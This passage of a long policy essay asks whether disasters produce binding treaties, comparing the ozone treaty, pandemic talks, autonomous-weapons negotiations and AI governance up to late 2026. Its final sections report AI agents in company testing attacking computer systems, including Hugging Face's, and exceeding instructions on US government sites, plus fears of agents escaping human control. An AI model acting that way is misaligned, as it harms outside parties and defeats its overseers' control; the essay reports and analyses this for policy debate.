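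The State Department also argued, more practically, that without a treaty the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs at home, and American companies would bear costs that their foreign competitors avoided. In June 1987 Reagan approved every option that the State Department and the EPA had backed.

The ozone hole probably made a strong treaty easier to get in 1987, but the negotiators' case still rested on the 1974 theory. By the time formal negotiations opened in December 1986, newspapers had made the ozone layer a public issue again, and politicians did not have to understand the chemistry to see that something unexpected was happening. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, and an American coalition of about 500 companies began publicly supporting international controls in 1986, after the hole was discovered, though both had also been following the older research.

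The ozone hole's effect on the later tightening of the treaty is much clearer. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the hole and that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and Asia. Governments then acted far faster than expected at Montreal. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

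### Substitutes, trade and a treaty that could change

The Option Space says that by this time DuPont had developed profitable alternatives, which turned the company from an opponent into a supporter. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives a more complicated account. DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme only in 1986. As late as 1988 the industry did not expect to make the main substitute for use in refrigerators on a commercial scale before 1993. DuPont then announced that it would start production by the end of 1990.

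Governments therefore signed the Protocol before most of the substitutes were ready. They had good reason to think substitutes were possible, since manufacturers had already largely stopped using CFCs in spray cans. Once the treaty guaranteed that the CFC market would shrink, companies had a reason to invest in replacements. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T found that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus fruit.

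Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later stop exporting to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing both customers and supplies. Each new member made joining more attractive. The trade rules did not settle whether the treaty was fair to developing countries. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts, and in 1990 members added a fund to help pay for the change. China and India joined after that.

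The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol also expected to be wrong about the details. Expert panels report regularly on the science and technology, and members use the findings to revise the targets. If consensus fails, a large majority can speed up the cuts in a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical to the list needs an amendment, which each state must ratify. Through such amendments the list grew from eight substances to more than ninety. Governments could accept a modest treaty in 1987 because they could strengthen it if the evidence got worse, and opponents could sign it hoping that stricter limits would prove unnecessary.

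### COVID-19 and an agreement nobody can sign

COVID-19 harmed every country. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge* (2025) puts the deaths at around seven million, and the true number is probably much higher. Governments already had a suitable body in the World Health Organization (WHO), whose constitution allows its members to adopt treaties. In December 2021 they agreed to negotiate one on pandemics.

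Earlier outbreaks had produced smaller changes. SARS killed about 800 people in 2003, and two years later governments revised the International Health Regulations, which set out what a country must report to WHO. The regulations legally bind WHO members unless they opt out, so SARS led to binding law, although The Option Space does not count the revision as a new binding treaty. The revision had been on WHO's agenda since 1995, and the outbreak helped get it finished. COVID-19 led to further amendments in 2024, which took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them.

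The new treaty was harder to negotiate. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after thirteen formal rounds of negotiations. The committee vote the day before was 124 to none, with eleven abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran among those abstaining, some of them because of concerns about national sovereignty. The United States did not vote. To reassure doubters, the text states that WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

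The delegates reached agreement by postponing the most disputed part. An annex will set the terms on which countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data and receive the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them. Participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production available to WHO during a pandemic. States can sign the agreement only after the Assembly has adopted the annex, according to *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The agreement will then need sixty ratifications to come into force.

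Governments planned to finish the annex by May 2026 but did not. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the dispute as it stood that November. African countries insist that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits are inseparable, and want countries or regions to keep their own samples and data. Companies would have to accept a country's conditions and sign a contract with WHO before using them. Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region, said that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back". In September, one of the agreement's architects had warned against losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In October, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the campaign group Third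 World Network, reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush.

On 13 November 2026, members promised to have the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex ready for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement therefore still binds no country five years after negotiations began.

The Option Space suggests that uncertainty about the virus's origin was one of the obstacles to cooperation. It certainly damaged relations between the United States and China. But negotiations on the annex are stuck on who gets the vaccines, and proof of the origin would not settle that. In 1986 every government wanted the same thing from its neighbours, whereas in a pandemic poorer countries want a guaranteed share of products that rich countries and their companies control. During COVID-19, the rich countries bought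 the doses first.

WHO's only earlier treaty of this kind was the tobacco convention of 2003, which came into force in 2005. Tobacco kills millions of people a year, but no sudden event had forced it onto the agenda. WHO has thus completed a binding treaty on a slow and familiar harm, but not yet on the largest shock in its history.

### Five conditions and a handful of cases

The Option Space compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 in order to judge what an AI accident might lead to. It asked when a warning shot produces an international agreement. Writers on AI use that term for an event that makes a larger future danger believable without being a global catastrophe itself. The comparison names five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

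- **Existing institutions:** a body with technical knowledge and diplomatic standing can call governments together and draft quickly.
- **Clear attribution:** nobody can reasonably dispute what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm:** the damage directly affects several countries.
- **Political alignment:** governments have incentives strong enough to overcome their rivalry.
- **Available solutions:** a technical or legal answer is ready for use.

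The table applies them to all seven shocks described above.

| Shock | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Available solution | New binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | Barely | Yes | Threatened | No | Detailed plan | No |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | Disarmament talks | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Draft treaty | Test ban |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Voluntary codes | No |
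| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary guidelines | Two conventions |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not until 1988 | Threatened | After a struggle | In part | Montreal Protocol |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Draft amendment | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | No | In part | Amended regulations only |

Of the possible conditions for binding law, clear attribution has the least support. The cause was obvious in three cases that led to no new law, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what was causing the ozone hole. Harm across borders, or the threat of it, was present every time binding law followed, but it was also present after Hiroshima, when no such law followed. An existing institution seems to help but is not enough, as Fukushima and the unfinished pandemic annex show.

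Political alignment matches the results best, but this match means less than it seems to, because the usual evidence that governments were willing to agree is that they did. The condition is therefore hard to check in advance. Ozone comes closest to an independent check, because American industry announced that it would accept controls a year before the Montreal Protocol was signed. The cost of complying may be more useful to look at. The 1986 conventions were cheap for nearly every country, but the Swiss amendment proposed after Fukushima and the pandemic annex were not.

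Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions that tend to occur together, and the original comparison had only four main cases. The Option Space chose them because they are well documented, often come up in discussions of AI, and had different results. That makes them better than a list of successes, but not a fair sample of all shocks. The article describes its conditions as "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". The cases also influenced one another. The voluntary guidelines that helped in 1986 dated from after Three Mile Island, and the conventions that followed Chernobyl left less for governments to do after Fukushima.

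Every case in the comparison also begins with a shock, so the comparison cannot show what difference the shock made. The Option Space mentions two treaties that governments negotiated before any major disaster, on Antarctica in 1959 and on outer space in 1967, but does not examine them. In both places, each Cold War rival could foresee the other gaining an advantage, and neither had yet committed much that it would have to give up.

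## Autonomous weapons: law sought in advance

Autonomous weapons are a harder subject for early agreement than Antarctica or outer space, since armies are already buying and using them. They are otherwise the AI case closest to 1864, because the talks take place in Geneva, the ICRC is again pressing for a treaty, and the treaty would again belong to humanitarian law. In October 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general asked governments to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to work on an "instrument" for two more years, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

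### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A person switches it on, and its sensors and software then determine what it strikes. The user probably does not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose pilot picks the target remotely is therefore not autonomous in this sense.

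Weapons that fit this definition have long existed. For decades, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. A landmine is a crude example, since whoever steps on it sets it off. AI lets a weapon recognise more kinds of things and search a larger area.

The legal problem begins with the rule of distinction, because the software has to tell soldiers from civilians. It may recognise a tank by its shape, but whether a person is a fighter, or has just surrendered, depends on behaviour and context that are much harder to read. An object's status can also change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes it.

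Proportionality is hard to judge for a commander who does not know when or where the strike will happen, because a road that is empty at dawn may be crowded at noon. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because courts usually convict people of war crimes for what they intended or knew. If a software error sends a weapon into an ambulance, the operator did not intend to hit it and the programmer knew nothing about the battle.

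Opponents of a treaty reply that existing law already covers the problem, because it bars commanders from using weapons whose effects they cannot limit. They are right about that rule, and the ICRC agrees that existing law restricts autonomous weapons. But without a treaty, each government would decide for itself how much control is enough, and the ICRC thinks that leaves too much unsettled.

### What the ICRC wants

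In May 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people. It would allow the rest under limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate. Armies could therefore still use autonomous weapons against missiles, tanks and warships.

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the more ambitious part. The ICRC argues in a 2026 working paper that it is difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also argues that police forces might adopt them and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them. The first argument continues the work of the 1864 Geneva Convention, because it is about protecting soldiers who can no longer fight.

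### Talks that any state could stop

The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members include the United States, Russia, China and India. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's members asked their chair in 2013 to call an informal meeting of experts. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed, and in 2019 it agreed eleven non-binding principles. The members hold a review conference about every five years, and campaigners hoped the one in December 2021 would open treaty negotiations. It gave the experts ten more days of meetings instead. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, complained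 that the convention's rules let a few states block the majority.

Supporters of a treaty then went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions on such matters are not binding. In 2023, Austria and 43 other states introduced a resolution on the urgent need to act, and 164 states voted for it, according to the ICRC. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 161 votes for the following year's resolution and 156 for the 2025 one, which the United States opposed after voting in favour twice. The 2025 resolution only called on the CCW's members to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiations".

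The draft came from a new mandate that the members gave the experts in November 2023, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes it. The experts could write the substance of a treaty even though no one had agreed to have one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put a single text before the delegates and revised it after each session. By September 2025, 42 countries considered it good enough to start negotiating, and a year later more than 70 did.

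### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on testing and accountability. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records governments' reactions. In den Bosch called the outcome "monumental". The American delegate was particularly pleased with the agreed description of the weapons, which had "long eluded" the group.

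The experts had dropped some of the content to reach consensus. Until December 2025, the chair's text restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships. By July 2026 that restriction was gone, and the text did not ban targeting people. The Austrian delegate said that a few delegations had then brought fundamental changes to the last session and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how soldiers should apply human control in practice.

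At the same meeting Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons had large advantages, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States wanted more time, with more meetings each year, to work out how existing law applies. India supported further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology, while China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Russia and the United States raised most of the objections, but the opposition was somewhat wider.

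### Five days in November

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol over 25 days of meetings in 2027. The proposal contained no prohibitions of its own and would have built on the September text, as Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

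A clear majority then backed a version with a 2028 deadline. The table shows how the wording changed over the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| When | Wording before the delegates |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
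| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly specifying and codifying existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The experts have two years and may still produce a binding protocol, but Russia or the United States can prevent that at any point. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but other accounts are similar to his. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms-producing countries, and the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate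 to negotiate.

### Libya, Ukraine and Gaza

The 2021 review conference declined to open negotiations on autonomous weapons despite their reported use in Libya, which should have helped the case for negotiating if disasters bring law. In March 2021, months before the conference, a UN panel of experts described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating soldiers there the year before. The weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, which the panel called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the passage, and the British campaign group took it as clear evidence that governments had to start negotiating.

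The panel's account was too limited to support strong conclusions. The panel did not state that the drones had chosen their own targets on that occasion or that they had killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator selects every target.

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links that drones depend on. Engineers have responded with software that keeps a drone on course to its target after the signal fails. Usually the operator has already picked the target, so these drones are only partly autonomous. Some makers say their drones can also find targets alone, but outsiders cannot reliably check how often soldiers use them that way.

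The most detailed reporting concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds approving each one. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even if the report is accurate, a person approved each target, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon and the CCW talks do not cover it. The ICRC has argued since 2019 that software that advises on targets must not displace human judgement, but its treaty proposal would not cover such software.

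As of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ICRC says autonomous weapons are already a reality. Both can be true because the ICRC's definition includes weapons aimed at objects. But without a confirmed case of a weapon targeting people, it is hard for campaigners to point to an event as an example of what the treaty would prevent.

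None of these cases meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event, in which the public and policymakers learn of a sudden harm at virtually the same time. News of the Libyan attack came a year later, in a long report about an arms embargo. The change in Ukraine has been gradual. Armies also keep the relevant facts secret, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises its targets can learn to fool it.

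The harm autonomous weapons cause does not look unusual. A drone that picks its own victim leaves the same wounds as one with a pilot, and the video looks the same to an outsider. By contrast, soldiers blinded by gas in 1915 had injuries that no ordinary shell could have caused.

Henry Dunant reached Castiglione as a private citizen and could describe what he saw, but he had no draft treaty, and it took other people nearly two years to supply one. By contrast, the lawyers campaigning on autonomous weapons have had detailed proposals for years, but the people who know what happened in a particular strike are mostly soldiers and engineers on one side of the war. A wounded man can tell a visitor that nobody came to help him, but not whether a human being chose him as a target.

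### Why 1864 was easier

Armies gave up almost nothing by accepting the rules of 1864, but they would lose a lot by giving up autonomous weapons. An autonomous drone keeps working when the enemy jams its signal, and one soldier can launch many of them. The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a shock so far, but it has probably done more to convince governments that these weapons are useful than to alarm them, so it may have made binding rules less likely. The ICRC would not ban autonomous weapons used against military objects, partly to limit what armies would have to give up, much as the ban on blinding lasers still allowed the lasers that armies needed for aiming.

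Reciprocity was also easier to check in 1864, when armies could see whether their surgeons came home. Two drones that look identical may run different software, and a wreck may not reveal which was installed. A government that accepted the ban proposed by the ICRC would have to trust its enemies to keep it, or accept inspectors who could read its code. Governments did not accept that kind of intrusion for chemical weapons until the 1990s.

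The Convention of 1864 needed no elaborate definitions because everyone knew what a hospital or a surgeon was, whereas the CCW's experts had been meeting for twelve years before they agreed on what counted as an autonomous weapon.

The diplomats of 1864 also had an easier procedure, since their treaty could take effect without Austria and Russia. Under the CCW's consensus rule, either country could have blocked it. France, which the diplomats had to satisfy, objected to only one feature of the treaty, whereas in November 2026 Russia objected to negotiating at all.

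### Early law, or delay

At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called the present "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later helped write the plan for international control that became the Baruch Plan. The comparison conveys the urgency well but is not very encouraging, because that plan came after the bomb and failed.

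The optimistic reading of the talks rests on the September text, in which 128 states, including the main military powers, agreed on a description of the weapon and on the need for human judgement and control before any disaster had occurred. The conventions that followed Chernobyl grew out of voluntary guidelines of similar quality. If an autonomous weapon one day undeniably kills a crowd of civilians, diplomats will not have to start by arguing over definitions. The two-year timetable also keeps Russia and the United States in the talks. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but still warned against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea and India also feared competing sets of rules.

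On a pessimistic reading, the talks are a way to avoid a decision. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the November decision an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. With each year of delay, armies acquire more of these weapons and have more reason to oppose limits on them. The rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature disappeared from the text during the talks. Drafts can also take decades to become binding, as the Brussels text of 1874 did only in 1899.

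The pessimists' account of the November conference is more convincing. The conference changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" because Russia would not accept "negotiate", and it removed the only mention of prohibitions. States have not yet accepted a binding rule, which is the standard applied to the other cases, and the UN secretary-general's target date of 2026 has passed without negotiations starting. The September text is an achievement, but for now its value depends on some later event that changes the Russian and American positions.

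Governments that want a treaty sooner could write one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would be closer to the method of 1864, when a willing group signed first and invited the rest to join. But landmines had maimed many thousands of civilians by 1997, so campaigners could bring victims to the negotiations. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours left it after the invasion of Ukraine.

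## General-purpose AI, 2022 to 2026

Governments moved faster on general-purpose AI than on autonomous weapons, and they did so before it had caused a disaster. General-purpose AI systems, such as those behind chatbots, can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. People in the field call the most capable current systems frontier AI. Within two years of the first popular chatbot, governments had produced a summit declaration, a European law and a treaty. But the declaration is not binding, the European Commission has sought to delay part of the law, and the treaty was still awaiting ratifications at the start of 2026.

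### The ChatGPT moment

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By a widely repeated estimate, it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023. The technology was only slightly newer than what OpenAI already sold to programmers, but now anyone, including government ministers, could type a question and get a fluent answer. People have since used "ChatGPT moment" for any event that suddenly shows the public what a technology can do.

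The launch was sudden, and the public and policymakers learned of it at the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires. But it harmed no particular place or community. It drew attention because people could see what the system could do.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. No company did. In May, hundreds of experts, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three leading Western laboratories, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were making a prediction about future systems, since nobody could point to victims.

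### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Britain invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed its declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to keep meeting. The declaration has no legal force and sets no limits on AI.

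The summit's more lasting product was a new kind of institution, the AI safety institute. Britain founded one to test frontier models, and the United States announced its own. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes in a network, which nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched that November. Also in Seoul, 16 companies signed frontier safety commitments, according to a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would hold a model back. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the company's promises from both summits as voluntary, and no one can sue or fine a company for breaking them.

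Political support soon weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. That year Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name.

President Biden had gone further than the Bletchley summit. Two days before it began, he signed an executive order that required companies to report to the government when they trained very large models. The order was binding and had come without a disaster. But a president can revoke an executive order alone, which makes it easier to undo than a treaty or a statute, and President Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025.

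The institutes survived after the enthusiasm that created them faded. In November 2026 the British institute wrote the letter on which Prime Minister Andy Burnham based his case for a global agreement. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines served a similar purpose after Chernobyl.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive binding law on AI, and it was well under way before ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, after several years of preparation. By then, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the Dutch government had resigned over the scandal in January 2021. But the Commission had already set out its plans in a white paper in 2020.

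The original proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for others it classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loan applicants. ChatGPT did not fit this design well, because one model could serve thousands of purposes. The European Parliament and national governments therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. ChatGPT's release changed the content of a law already going through the legislature, much as Birkland's later work would predict.

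The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. All these developers must document how they built their models. Those whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

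The law applies in all 27 member states and to any company that offers a model there, including American and Chinese developers. It has already changed what companies publish. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the Act's code of practice and California's frontier AI law. This framework is tied to legal thresholds for computing power, whereas OpenAI wrote its older Preparedness Framework for its own purposes and can redefine it at will.

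The rules on high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Technical standards were not ready, and European companies had complained about the cost. The proposal did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

The Act does not cover military or national security uses. It also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, but the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models not yet available to the public.

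### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI on 17 May 2024. The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The organisation began studying the idea in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations.

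States that join must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each state must also address risks from the rest of the private sector but may choose how. The treaty does not cover matters of national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A conference of the parties reviews progress, but no court or inspectorate enforces the text.

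Ten parties, including the European Union, the United States, Britain and Israel, signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty when it opened in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. China has not signed. The treaty takes legal force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council. It did not have enough by the start of 2026, so, like the naval articles of 1868, it had been written as binding law and signed but was not in force.

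The Council of Europe's AI convention is a counterexample to the claim that treaties need a disaster, because governments negotiated and adopted it without one. It also fits the pattern of early law being easy to comply with, since most of the first signatories already had human rights legislation that covered much of it, and it did not require anyone to stop training a model.

### Models that could hack, and agents that did

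By early 2026 Anthropic had built a model called Mythos with a striking ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that laws requiring companies only to be open about risks were no longer enough, though he had supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. He argued that "now the risks are clearly here" and that governments should regulate frontier models as they regulate aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the authorities to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He based his argument on what a model could do rather than on damage it had done.

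In the same month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Quartz (2026) quotes Clark comparing the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

The first widely known incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had slowed model development, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model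 learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability.

### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause became public on about 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the news came hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had gained access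 to nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website.

The pause changed OpenAI's practice. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI chose them itself. No regulator ordered the pause or judged whether it was safe to resume.

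The pause did not lead any government to adopt new binding rules either. That week President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, found the White House still showing little interest on 6 October. OpenAI's incident took place inside a private company, which investigated itself and published the result, whereas a public accident at a nuclear plant normally brings an official inquiry, as Three Mile Island did.

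### Cyberattacks in the autumn

Unlike OpenAI's incidents, the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 obviously harmed people outside the industry. Human criminals carried out these attacks, using AI as a tool. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that Britain had seen more of them in November than in the previous six months combined. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he said there was evidence that AI had helped an attack on the work and pensions ministry that had forced services offline the week before.

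The evidence of harm is clearer than the evidence of AI's part in it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, but thought they were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). A government that accepts this view will want better defences first and limits on AI models second. An official who cannot tell how much worse AI made a particular attack also has a weaker case for an AI treaty than a nuclear inspector had for a reactor treaty in 1986.

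The British government plans new cybersecurity reviews and legislation, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026). A dedicated AI law will have to wait for an international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), though some members of parliament want stronger oversight at home sooner.

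### What the companies promised

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the incident at Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Amodei granted that "no one was hurt" in the incident and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about the same behaviour in a more capable system. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group of agents might be able to take control of machines across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

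Amodei treated the incident as a warning shot and asked other companies to act as if it had happened to them. He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought the extra time would have been wasted. Researchers could not have learned much about how AI goes wrong from the models of that time, he argued, because they were too weak.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts with the same access as employees, who would check a company's safety practices and report incidents.
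- **Democratic coordination:** common standards, and limits on the pace of progress, among companies in democratic countries.
- **Global coordination:** agreement with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The second would require other companies' cooperation, and probably the government's help, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break cartel law.

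OpenAI had reached a similar position a few days earlier. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, borrowed Kingdon's idea of a policy window in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress to pass compulsory safety rules before it adjourned and endorsed four Californian bills. He wrote that OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills but had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. He wanted the rules to cover only the few frontier laboratories, sparing smaller companies, and warned against using them to restrict open models.

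More than 1,100 people at the frontier laboratories, Amodei among them, had also asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief lists the objections that followed, including that the request was naive about China and the suspicion that big companies wanted rules to keep out small ones. Critics also pointed out that the industry could in theory stop the work itself, without Washington. That objection is fair for any one company's worst risks, and OpenAI's pauses show that a company can act alone for a fortnight. It is less convincing for a long slowdown, because a company that stops for a year may lose its place to a rival.

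### The November proposals

On 23 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up human control over the future. They took up Pachocki's idea and proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

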